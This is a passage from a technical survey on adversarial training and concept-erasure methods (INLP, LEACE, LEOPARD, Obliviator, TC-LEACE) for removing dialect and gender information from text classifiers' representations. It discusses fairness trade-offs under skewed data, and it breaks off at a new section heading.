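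In an example with invented weights, the encoder represents a happy AAE tweet as a vector that includes the number v. The task classifier gives v a weight of 2 and predicts "happy" with 80% probability. The adversary gives v a weight of 1 and predicts AAE with 70% probability. The gradient of each loss with respect to v is −weight × (1 − predicted probability), which is −0.4 for mood and −0.3 for dialect. Ordinary training would raise v, which would also make dialect easier to predict. Adversarial training reverses the dialect gradient and multiplies it by λ. With λ = 1, the reversed gradient is +0.3 and the total is −0.1, so the encoder still raises v, but only a quarter as fast. With λ = 2, the total is +0.2, so the encoder lowers v even though this makes the mood prediction worse.

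Large values of λ can make training fail. At λ = 5, Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier never did better than guessing. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls the method "often touchy" because poor settings make training diverge quickly.

### What a fresh attacker recovers

On balanced tweets, the training appeared to work. The adversary's accuracy rose briefly, then fell to about 50% and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then ran their attacker test, using the same architecture and tweets as for the adversary. The attacker recovered dialect 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on 166,000 tweets not used in the training.

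| Main task | Attribute | Leakage, no adversary | Leakage, one adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, one adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | Dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions another user | Dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

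A likely reason for the difference is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. The encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights, whereas the attacker learns from vectors that no longer change. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had removed dialect information only from the tweets it trained on. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets still identified the dialect of the remaining 10% with 62.2% accuracy.

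They also looked for the source of the leak by joining the word vectors of one encoder to the recurrent network of another. A leaky recurrent network with guarded word vectors leaked 67.8%, while a guarded recurrent network with leaky word vectors leaked 59.3%. Most of the information therefore came through the recurrent network, which reads the words in order, but the word vectors contributed too. The tweets that nearly all of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly, perhaps because training seldom updates the vectors of rare words.

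### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways to strengthen the adversary. Neither widening its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 nor changing λ helped on the sentiment task, although some widths helped with gender and age. Training against two adversaries with different starting weights left more leakage than training against one (57.4%), and training against five left less (54.8%). With ten, the model could not learn the main task. Each of the 14 settings has only one figure, so part of the improvement with five adversaries may be luck.

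Under an 80/20 skew, one adversary cut the leakage of dialect from 73.5% to 60.6%. Every wider adversary and every other value of λ left more leakage. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, but task accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. If the development tweets had the same skew, successful removal would cause some of that loss, because a classifier that stops using dialect gives up a useful clue.

Later work suggests matching the adversary to the expected attacker. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) applied adversaries to a different shortcut, in which a classifier can predict the label from the second sentence of a pair alone. Five adversaries left less of the shortcut for a new classifier to relearn than one did. Against both linear and non-linear probes, an adversary of the same type as the probe protected better.

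#### A separate scrubbing layer

In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) put a small network, the scrubber, between a fine-tuned BERT and the task classifier. They also changed the training objective from increasing the adversary's error to increasing the entropy of its prediction, which is highest at 50/50. With two groups, the adversary can have a large error by being confidently wrong. If it gives every African American English tweet a 90% chance of being Standard American English, its loss is high, but anyone can recover the dialect by reversing its answers.

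A probe's F1 score measured leakage on the balanced dialect tweets, where guessing scores 50. The probe scored 81.7 on BERT fine-tuned without an adversary and 58.2 on the scrubber's output, while the F1 score for sentiment fell from 76.9 to 72.9. The probe still scored 69.7 on the vectors that BERT passed to the scrubber, so an organisation that stored those vectors would get much less protection. On the mention detection task, the probes for gender and age fell to chance or near it (48.6 and 50.5), with almost no loss on the main task.

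These results are more encouraging than Elazar and Goldberg's, but they concern only leakage. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues did not compare error rates between groups, and they describe all their datasets as balanced. Their proof that the scrubber converges without leaking assumes an adversary that predicts the attribute as well as possible, a condition that failed in the earlier trial. Their biography result needs particular caution because a probe recovered the occupation with an F1 score of 99.9, while other BERT-based classifiers label only about 82% to 86% of biographies correctly.

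### The dispute about leakage

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned whether the leaks matter outside the tweets on which Elazar and other researchers had measured them. The gender and age data came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, so an attacker could appear to recognise gender by learning the habits of particular people.

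They repeated the experiment on the mention task and tested the attackers on new texts. On tweets from 100 newly collected authors, the gender attackers scored 50.9% without adversarial training and 52.6% with it, neither significantly different from chance. On blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, all the attackers scored between 48% and 51% except the one for age on blogs, which scored 55.1%. Twenty-eight people who read the tweets with the most confident correct predictions could not reliably tell the author's gender either.

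This is a fair criticism of random splits, and later tests of leakage should keep each author's texts on one side of the split. But information still leaked when Barrett and colleagues tested the attackers on tweets from the original collection by authors absent from the training data. Without an adversary, age leaked at 67.9% and gender at 56.8%. With an adversary, both leaked at about 53.5%, still significantly above chance.

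A failed transfer does not make the vectors safe. An attacker trained on tweets may do badly on hotel reviews, but somebody who knows the gender of a few thousand reviewers could train a new attacker on those reviews. The criticism is weaker for dialect, which Barrett and colleagues did not test. Dialect labels come largely from a tweet's wording, so the same cues should identify other tweets labelled in the same way. The 59.7% accuracy on unseen tweets supports this.

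### Why skew sets the goal against the task

Complete success would cause a different problem. A representation that is independent of the attribute guarantees demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that two groups' error rates under demographic parity must then satisfy

error(group 1) + error(group 2) ≥ |P(happy | group 1) − P(happy | group 2)|.

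If 80% of a group's tweets are happy and the classifier labels only 50% of them happy, at least 30% of its labels for that group must be wrong. In the 400/100/100/400 table, suppose the classifier labels the same share p of tweets happy in both dialects. Its error rate is then at least 0.8 − p for AAE and at least p − 0.2 for SAE, and these bounds add up to 0.6. At p = 0.5, both dialects can have an error rate of 30%. At p = 0.8, the classifier can be perfect on AAE, but it is wrong about at least 60% of SAE tweets. No choice of p gives an overall accuracy above 70%, which is less than the 80% available from predicting the label from the dialect alone.

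The bound depends on the difference in label rates, which is only 0.085 for identity mentions in CivilComments. When removal is incomplete, the bound falls by the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. If the best possible attacker identifies the group correctly 60% of the time, given equal numbers from each group, that distance is 0.2 and the bound in the running example falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

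On a balanced test set, such as Moji's, the label rates are equal, so the bound is zero. The conflict remains in training, however, because mood alone correctly predicts the dialect of 80% of the skewed tweets. The encoder could reduce the adversary's accuracy to chance only by hiding the mood as well.

#### One adversary for each label

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) avoids this conflict by training a separate adversary for each label, one on happy tweets and the other on sad tweets. Mood is constant within each set, so it can't help either adversary predict dialect, and the encoder can keep it. A vector that recorded only the mood, and recorded it perfectly, would give neither adversary any information about dialect.

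Zhao and colleagues prove that if the two groups' representations have the same distribution within each label, every classifier built on them satisfies equalized odds. The lower bound on the errors no longer applies. The classifier's demographic parity gap is also at most that of the perfect classifier, which is 0.6 in the running example.

Zhao and colleagues also score the adversaries differently, using the balanced error rate, which adds the error rates for the two groups. Because 80% of the happy tweets are in AAE, an adversary could be right on 80% of them by always answering "AAE", whatever the vector. Under the balanced error rate, that strategy scores 0 + 1 = 1, the same as tossing a coin. They use the balanced error rate for the main task too, so that both labels count equally.

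The guarantee depends on accurate labels. If annotators marked harmless AAE tweets as abusive, an encoder that aligns the dialects within the "abusive" class will mix those tweets with abusive SAE tweets, and nothing in training will push the classifier to separate them.

### Trials on skewed tweets and biographies

Several adversaries help little if they all learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, add a penalty that pushes the adversaries' hidden representations to be orthogonal, so that each one detects dialect differently. They used the Moji tweets, with DeepMoji as a fixed encoder followed by two trainable layers. The table gives averages over ten runs. The gap in true negative rate for one mood equals the gap in true positive rate for the other.

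| Training | Accuracy | TPR gap | True negative rate gap | Leakage, hidden layer | Leakage, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three independent adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

One adversary more than halved the TPR gap and made the classifier more accurate, since relying on dialect did not help on the test set. Adding two more independent adversaries brought no clear further improvement. The diverse adversaries produced the smallest gaps, and their TPR gap varied about half as much between runs as a single adversary's.

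The adversaries changed how the classifier's output depended on dialect, yet dialect could still be predicted from the hidden layer almost as well as before. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the fixed encoder and recommend fine-tuning it with the adversary. The fixed encoder cannot be the whole explanation, since the two trainable layers could in principle have discarded the information.

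#### Adversaries that know the label

Zhao and colleagues' separate adversaries cannot share what they learn about dialect, and with 28 occupations, each adversary has few examples. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) therefore built a single adversary in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, with one component shared by all labels and an extra component for each label. The adversary adds the output of the shared component to the output of the component for the text's true label, then predicts the group from the sum.

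The next table gives test results, averaged over five runs, for the version of each method that was fairest on the development set while losing no more than 5% of accuracy there. The biographies fall into four groups by gender and economic status, and the measure adds up the groups' deviations from the overall TPR, so the gaps are larger than in other trials on the same data.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
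|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 38.8 | 81.5% | 44.5 |
| Plain adversary | 68.1% | 7.1 | 77.2% | 38.0 |
| Label as an extra input | 67.9% | 6.3 | 77.6% | 40.1 |
| One adversary for each label | 68.3% | 4.7 | 77.6% | 34.5 |
| Shared and label-specific parts | 70.3% | 4.8 | 77.6% | 36.3 |
| The same, with balanced adversary training | 71.4% | 9.6 | 77.3% | 37.0 |
| Shared and label-specific parts, diverse adversaries | 72.4% | 4.1 | 77.5% | 36.3 |

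Knowing the label made the adversary somewhat more effective, but the clearest gain on the tweets was more stable accuracy. Across the five runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10 points for the plain adversary and 0.5 for the new design. A plain adversary with more parameters than the new design still had a larger gap, so size alone does not explain the improvement. On the biographies, the adversaries mostly differ by less than the variation between runs. Han and colleagues prefer their design to separate adversaries on average, but at this accuracy threshold the separate ones had at least as small a gap on both datasets.

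Every adversary was much less effective on the biographies than on the tweets, partly because examples were scarce. Only 28% of the biographies have labels for both gender and economic status, and these include about two female rappers from outside the wealthy countries.

Balancing the adversary's training did not help. Han and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer group within each label, expecting a better adversary and therefore better removal. On the tweets, the gap doubled from 4.8 to 9.6. They suggest that the main classifier still learned mostly from the majority group within each label, and that an adversary trained on the same imbalance could detect what it had learned. Another possible reason is that they balanced only the adversary's learning step. When the encoder learned to hide the group, each text counted equally, so the majority still had four fifths of the weight. The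 result therefore does not contradict Zhao and colleagues, who use the balanced error in both steps.

### Dialect in hate-speech detection

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested adversarial removal on data that probably has both skew and labelling errors. They used Twitter datasets of 25,000 and 100,000 tweets and inferred dialect with Blodgett and colleagues' model. They first trained the encoder and classifier normally, then alternated between training the adversary and training the encoder to push the adversary's output towards 0.5. In the second phase, hiding dialect had 95% of the weight in the encoder's loss.

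They counted how often the classifier wrongly flagged AAE tweets as offensive or abusive. They tested it on AAE tweets that annotators had marked harmless, taken from the same dataset, and on 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, which they assumed were all harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets | Wrongly flagged, ordinary | Wrongly flagged, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
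| 100,000 tweets | African American users | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 25,000 tweets | African American users | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the larger dataset, wrongful flags fell by 2 to 3 points and accuracy fell by about 1 point. With the smaller one, wrongful flags did not fall. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had marked 97% of its AAE test tweets as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones, so the apparent 4-point rise in wrongful flags amounts to about two tweets. But the larger sample of African American users' tweets shows no improvement either, so the extreme skew is a more likely cause than the small number of harmless tweets. The adversary did not take the label into account, and when nearly every AAE tweet is labelled toxic, an encoder can hardly remove information about dialect without also removing information about toxicity.

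Training against several adversaries generally removed more dialect information than training against one, but it did not reliably reduce false positives. Xia and colleagues report false positives only for tweets in African American English, so a classifier that flagged fewer tweets in every dialect would also score better on their measure.

### Recent trials with language-model encoders

In recruitment, a simpler alternative to adversarial removal is to delete the words that reveal gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared the two methods on 24,000 synthetic CVs. They turned the biographies into vectors with nine pre-trained models, including two from OpenAI, and trained networks to predict suitability scores that the dataset's builders had deliberately biased by gender. A separate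 classifier identified gender from the original CVs at least 96.9% of the time, and from CVs with the revealing words deleted 74.5% to 80.2% of the time.

The dataset also contains unbiased scores, which show whom the network should have chosen. The table shows averages over the nine models. The recall gap is the difference between men and women in the share of those truly in the top 100 whom the network also placed in its top 100.

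| Biographies | Adversary | Less common gender in the top 100, per 100 of the other | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 28 | 54 |
| Original | Yes | 55 | 31 |
| Scrubbed | No | 75 | 16 |
| Scrubbed | Yes | 76 | 19 |

Gradient reversal improved both measures for all nine models on the original biographies, but scrubbing alone did better. After scrubbing, adding an adversary narrowed the recall gap for five models and widened it for four. Some of these differences are probably noise, because each recall figure is based on about 50 people and one more correct classification changes it by 2 points. Scrubbing works here because a few words carry most of the information about gender, but it is not an option for dialect.

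Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, added gradient reversal to RoBERTa for hate-speech detection, with an adversary that predicts which of eight groups a post is about. They measured how well the words that most influenced each prediction matched the words annotators had marked as their reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 0.058 to 0.036 with the adversary alone, and accuracy rose by about 1 point. They did not compare error rates between groups, so it is unclear whether the classifier also treated the groups more evenly.

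Adversarial training also needs the sensitive attribute for its training texts. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) uses a model trained on other data to predict gender for biographies. Adapting that model to the biographies made its gender predictions more accurate and the occupation classifier fairer.

A related difficulty arises when privacy rules keep the sensitive attribute from the developer. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, let a developer and an auditor exchange only small add-on modules for a frozen model, so neither sees the other's data. They tested this on photographs of faces rather than text. Adversarial training improved demographic parity and equality of false positive rates only in some cases. A penalty that kept the developer's module orthogonal to the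 auditor's attribute-predicting module reduced bias more consistently.

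## Trials of erasing the attribute after training

Adversarial training changes the encoder, so it requires access to the encoder's weights, and it can fail if the settings are poor. Concept erasure is a simpler approach that leaves the encoder unchanged and puts one fixed transformation between its output and the classifier's final layer. Researchers fit the transformation on vectors whose attribute they know, apply it to every vector and retrain only the final layer. They don't need attribute labels for new texts.

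Ravfogel and colleagues define successful erasure by how well probes can predict the attribute from the vectors. A set of vectors is guarded against a class of probes if no probe in that class does better than always guessing the most common group. Linear guardedness covers linear probes, which compare a weighted sum of the vector's numbers with a cut-off. Nonlinear guardedness covers probes of any form, including neural networks. Vectors statistically independent of the attribute are guarded in both senses.

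### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier beats guessing. If w is the list of weights and w·x is the weighted sum for a vector x, each deletion replaces x with

x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w.

The new vector lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors whose weighted sum is zero, so the classifier can no longer tell the groups apart.

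Suppose an encoder turns each tweet into two numbers, which average (1, 1) for AAE tweets and (−1, −1) for SAE tweets. Within each dialect, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 2. The best linear classifier has the weights (2, 1) and identifies the dialect 89% of the time. A tweet at (3, −1) has a weighted sum of 5, so the deletion moves it to (3, −1) − (5/5)(2, 1) = (1, −2).

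After this step all the tweets lie on one line, but the AAE average is (−0.2, 0.4) and the SAE average is (0.2, −0.4), so a new classifier can still identify the dialect 63% of the time. A second round deletes the remaining direction and moves every tweet to (0, 0), which removes the dialect information along with all other information.

Real vectors are long enough for many rounds of deletion. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Deleting ten learned directions left 54.4% accuracy, while deleting ten derived from word pairs such as "he" and "she" left 80.7%, so gender was spread over many directions that people would not have guessed. For the biographies, they ran 300 rounds on BERT's vectors, which have 768 numbers.

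Repeated deletion may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single deletion along the line between the groups' averages protected against linear probes about as well as many rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less. In the example, that line has the direction (1, 1), and deleting it moves both averages to (0, 0) while leaving one usable number.

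### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose and others found the smallest change that makes the averages equal and published it as *LEACE* (2023). For an attribute with two values, their formula comes to

x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ,

where μ is the average of all vectors, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and w holds the weights of the best least-squares classifier for the attribute. The fraction measures how strongly a vector resembles one group, and the formula shifts the vector along the line between the averages by a matching amount. In the example, δ is (2, 2) and the tweet at (3, −1) moves to (1.33, −2.67).

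The table applies each method to the invented tweets.

| Erasure | Numbers left | Best linear probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 89% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 1 | 63% | 3.0 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| One deletion along the averages | 1 | 50% | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 1 | 50% | 3.3 |

LEACE guarantees that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including the usual logarithmic loss. If the two groups have equal averages, any linear score also has the same average in both groups. With a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average. A constant probe that gave every text that average score would therefore do at least as well.

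The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose three AAE tweets have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three SAE tweets have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, yet a cut-off at zero correctly identifies the dialect of four of the six tweets. For the same reason, a mood classifier built on linearly guarded vectors may still call more tweets happy in one dialect than in the other.

It also holds exactly only on the vectors used for fitting. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data a difference between the averages remains, and that its squared size grows with the ratio of vector length to the number of fitting examples. Developers therefore need many labelled texts to erase an attribute from long vectors.

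### Why nonlinear probes still succeed

Groups with equal averages can have very different distributions. If AAE tweets have the values −2 and 2 equally often and SAE tweets always have the value 0, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, but a probe that squares the value identifies every tweet's dialect. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recommend INLP only when a linear layer takes the vectors as input.

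*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with a neural probe. At each step, it uses the probe's gradient to move every vector towards a point where the probe cannot distinguish the groups. This can remove group differences that follow a curved boundary, but like INLP it protects only against the probes it has trained. Later methods try to make the whole distribution of vectors similar across groups.

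#### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which keeps a chosen number of directions and deletes the rest. It chooses the directions by gradient descent so that the remaining vectors have the same distribution in each group. To compare distributions, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 × average k between groups.

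The kernel k measures the similarity of two vectors. It is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. For the tweets at −2, 2 and 0, a kernel of width 1 gives 0.50 + 1.00 − 2 × 0.14 = 1.23, although the averages are equal. With this type of kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, and then no probe can succeed.

LEOPARD does not guarantee an MMD of zero, because training lowers an estimate of it from a finite sample, and there may be no useful set of directions in which the groups match. Saillenfest and Lemberger's cascaded LEOPARD first applies LEACE, which removes the difference in averages exactly.

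On biographies, cascaded LEOPARD kept 150 of BERT's 768 directions and reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Occupation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. After two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, gender accuracy was 58.8% and 56.4%, and occupation accuracy was 55.6% and 51.4%. On balanced tweets, both earlier methods did better than LEOPARD, with 53.7% accuracy for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment, compared with LEOPARD's 57.2% and 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that a linear deletion must discard many directions when the vectors encode an attribute nonlinearly.

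#### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train small networks to reshape the vectors instead of deleting directions. They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n texts, it is

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K(i, j) × L(i, j),

where K(i, j) is the similarity of the vectors of texts i and j, and L(i, j) is the similarity of their attributes. Both tables are first shifted so that every row and column averages zero. HSIC is high when texts by the same group tend to have similar vectors. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the vectors are independent of the attribute.

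Each round of Obliviator has two steps. First, a network learns new vectors with a low HSIC with the attribute and a high HSIC with the original vectors, the previous round's vectors and, if available, the target label. Second, the method keeps the nonlinear functions of the new vectors that have no covariance with the attribute and vary most with the information it aims to preserve. Their output is the input for the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network instead of working in rounds, erasure stalled before it was complete.

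In principle, an HSIC of zero means that no classifier, even a nonlinear one, can recover the attribute, but numerical training isn't guaranteed to reach zero. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the highest accuracy among ten nonlinear probes. With vectors from a fine-tuned BERT, the strongest earlier method left the best probe 12 points above chance for dialect on the mention task, 13 for dialect on the sentiment task and 14 for gender on biographies. With frozen BERT vectors and no use of target labels, the margins were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator brought the best probe close to chance in all these cases.

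Removing the last of the gender information took the longest. For biographies encoded by the fine-tuned model, with occupation labels available, lowering the gender probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 43 seconds, while lowering it from 63% to chance took 93 minutes.

Akbari and colleagues also compared encoders on the biographies. GPT-2's vectors behaved much like BERT's, while vectors from Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B lost less occupation accuracy for the same amount of erasure. With occupation labels, DeepSeek's vectors lost only a little accuracy even when erasure was complete. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models separate gender from occupation better. The encoders also differ in other ways, such as vector length (4,096 for DeepSeek and 768 for BERT).

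#### An autoencoder that receives the attribute

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published a simpler design in October 2026. An encoder network compresses the original vector x into a code z, and a decoder network tries to rebuild x from z and the attribute c. Training minimises

average ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ × HSIC(z, c).

Because the decoder receives the dialect separately, the code does not need to contain it, but must contain everything else the decoder needs to rebuild the vector. This preserves the other information without target labels.

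Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of c, the code is nonlinearly guarded and no other guarded code computed from x retains more information about x. The proof assumes that x is determined by two independent factors, the attribute and everything else, and that different combinations of the two always give different vectors. It does not show that training reaches this ideal outcome.

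After erasure with the autoencoder, classifiers could predict gender from BERT's representations of the biographies with about 56% accuracy, close to guessing, and occupation with about 74%. At a similar level of gender leakage, occupation accuracy with Obliviator was about 56% without occupation labels and 61% with them. The autoencoder took about 9 minutes, while Obliviator without occupation labels took 25.

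This trial gives weaker support to the claim about larger models. With gender at about 57%, the autoencoder lost about 8.5 points of occupation accuracy on DeepSeek's vectors and about 6.5 on BERT's. Obliviator's results on DeepSeek ranged from roughly 50% to 70%, much worse than the small loss Akbari and colleagues found. Any advantage for larger models may therefore depend on the method and how completely it erases the attribute.

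Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly, without relying on a particular probe. On the two tweet tasks, they drew 20 samples of the codes. The test never detected dependence on dialect with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it did so in 13 samples for the mention task and 10 for sentiment. The codes therefore still contain a little dialect information, though far less than the original vectors, for which 1,000 tweets were always enough to detect dependence.

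### Why skew is the hard case

Akbari and colleagues repeated the erasure on tweets with four degrees of skew. The table gives sentiment accuracy once Obliviator had reduced the dialect probe's accuracy to each level.

| Dialect probe | Happy tweets 50% AAE | 60% AAE | 70% AAE | 80% AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
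| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

In Obliviator's trial, removing most of the dialect information lowered accuracy by less than 1 point without skew and by nearly 15 points with an 80/20 skew. In the trial of INLP by Ravfogel and colleagues, the loss rose from 1 point to 17 as the skew increased. Accuracy before erasure also rose with the skew in that trial, so the test tweets were probably skewed too, and some of the loss came from no longer being able to use dialect to predict mood. In Obliviator's trial, accuracy before erasure fell as the skew increased, as it would on balanced test tweets, so erasure must have removed information about mood.

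Akbari and colleagues attribute the harm from erasure to sampling, because a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the true dependence between the vectors and dialect. But more data with the same skew would not help, as the normal-distribution example from the theory section shows when LEACE is applied to it. Each vector holds the tweet's content x, which averages +1 for happy tweets and −1 for sad ones, and a number a that is +1 for AAE and −1 for SAE. In the 400/100/100/400 mix, x averages +0.6 for AAE tweets and −0.6 for SAE tweets, because AAE tweets are happier in that dataset. LEACE has to equalise the averages of x as well as those of a, so it replaces x with x − 0.6a and sets a to zero.

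| Share labelled correctly | Content and dialect | After LEACE | After deleting a only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy AAE, sad SAE | 95% | 66% | 84% |
| Happy SAE, sad AAE | 62% | 95% | 84% |
| All tweets, 80/20 mix | 89% | 71% | 84% |
| All tweets, balanced mix | 79% | 80% | 84% |

LEACE reverses the error gap instead of closing it. The TPR for "happy" was 33 points higher for AAE tweets than for SAE tweets before erasure, and 29 points lower after it. Tweets with the same mood also still differ by dialect, since a random happy SAE tweet has a higher value than a random happy AAE tweet 80% of the time.

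He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If label and attribute are associated, vectors cannot be linearly guarded both over the whole dataset and within each label unless they lose all linear information about the label. Making the vectors fully independent of the attribute does not avoid the problem. A classifier with the same TPR and false positive rate (FPR) in both dialects would call 0.8 TPR + 0.2 FPR of the AAE tweets happy and 0.2 TPR + 0.8 FPR of the SAE tweets. Independence makes these shares equal, so TPR must equal FPR, and the predictions then carry no information about mood. On skewed data, any informative classifier built on perfectly erased vectors must therefore have an error gap.

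Skew also breaks the autoencoder's assumption that the attribute is independent of everything else. Simai and colleagues simulated this with three hidden variables, one of which they tied more and more closely to the attribute, as mood is tied to it in the skewed tweets. The codes hid the attribute however close the tie was, and they preserved the other two variables almost perfectly, but they gradually lost the tied variable as the tie grew closer.

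### Protecting information about the label

An obvious remedy is to erase the attribute within each label. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that gender could be unrecoverable across a whole dataset of biographies but still recoverable among the nurses. Their refined version of INLP therefore trains each round's classifier only on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, so that the classifier cannot use differences between occupations. They also used this version on the skewed tweets, where it did not prevent the large loss.

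TC-LEACE, introduced by He and colleagues, is a version of LEACE with the same aim. It calculates the difference between the groups' averages separately for each label and deletes only those differences, which span at most two directions when the label and attribute are both yes-or-no. In the example, this removes a and leaves x unchanged, producing the last column of the table. Both labels are needed only for fitting. The drawback is that dialect can still be predicted from mood, as it can by anyone who knows the mood and the skew.

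He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on images. In 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. An overall test did not reveal this, because an attacker did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost after LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed about as low as with LEACE. On photographs of celebrities, TC-LEACE helped mainly with pairs of strongly associated attributes.

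SPLINCE, another variant, equalises the groups' averages while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the label. He and colleagues point out that a retrained unregularised linear classifier will make the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. The trouble comes from equalising averages over a skewed dataset. According to the formula, if developers instead fit LEACE with the conditional-balance weights from the rebalancing trials, x averages zero in both dialects and LEACE removes only a.

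### Error gaps after erasure

Erasure usually reduced both leakage and error gaps. On BERT vectors of the biographies, INLP cut the root mean square gap in true positive rate between men and women from 18.4 to 9.5 points, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Obliviator reduced the gap from 15.7 to 4.6 points on BERT vectors and from 15.2 to 6.6 on DeepSeek vectors.

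Saillenfest and Lemberger's results show how much of such an improvement can come at the expense of the task.

| Vectors | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5% | 15.6 | 0.84 |
| LEOPARD, 350 directions | 72.7% | 10.4 | 0.27 |
| LEOPARD, 50 directions | 54.1% | 8.2 | 0.01 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 7.3 | 0.31 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 6.5 | 0.09 |

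Keeping 350 directions reduced the gap by a third and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Keeping only 50 reduced the gap by another 2 points and lowered accuracy by nearly 19 points. The smallest gaps in the table may partly reflect classifiers becoming worse at their task, since a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no gap.

Obliviator's trial on skewed tweets suggests that developers who care mainly about error gaps should stop erasing an attribute before a probe's accuracy at predicting it falls to chance. With an 80/20 skew, the error gap fell from 38.2 points to 23.5 when the probe predicted dialect with 75% accuracy, and to 9.2 when it did so with 65% accuracy. Reducing the probe's accuracy to 55% left the gap at 9.2 and lowered sentiment accuracy by another 6 points. On tweets with no skew, the gap started at 13.6 points and also remained at about 9.

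## Trials that need few or no group labels

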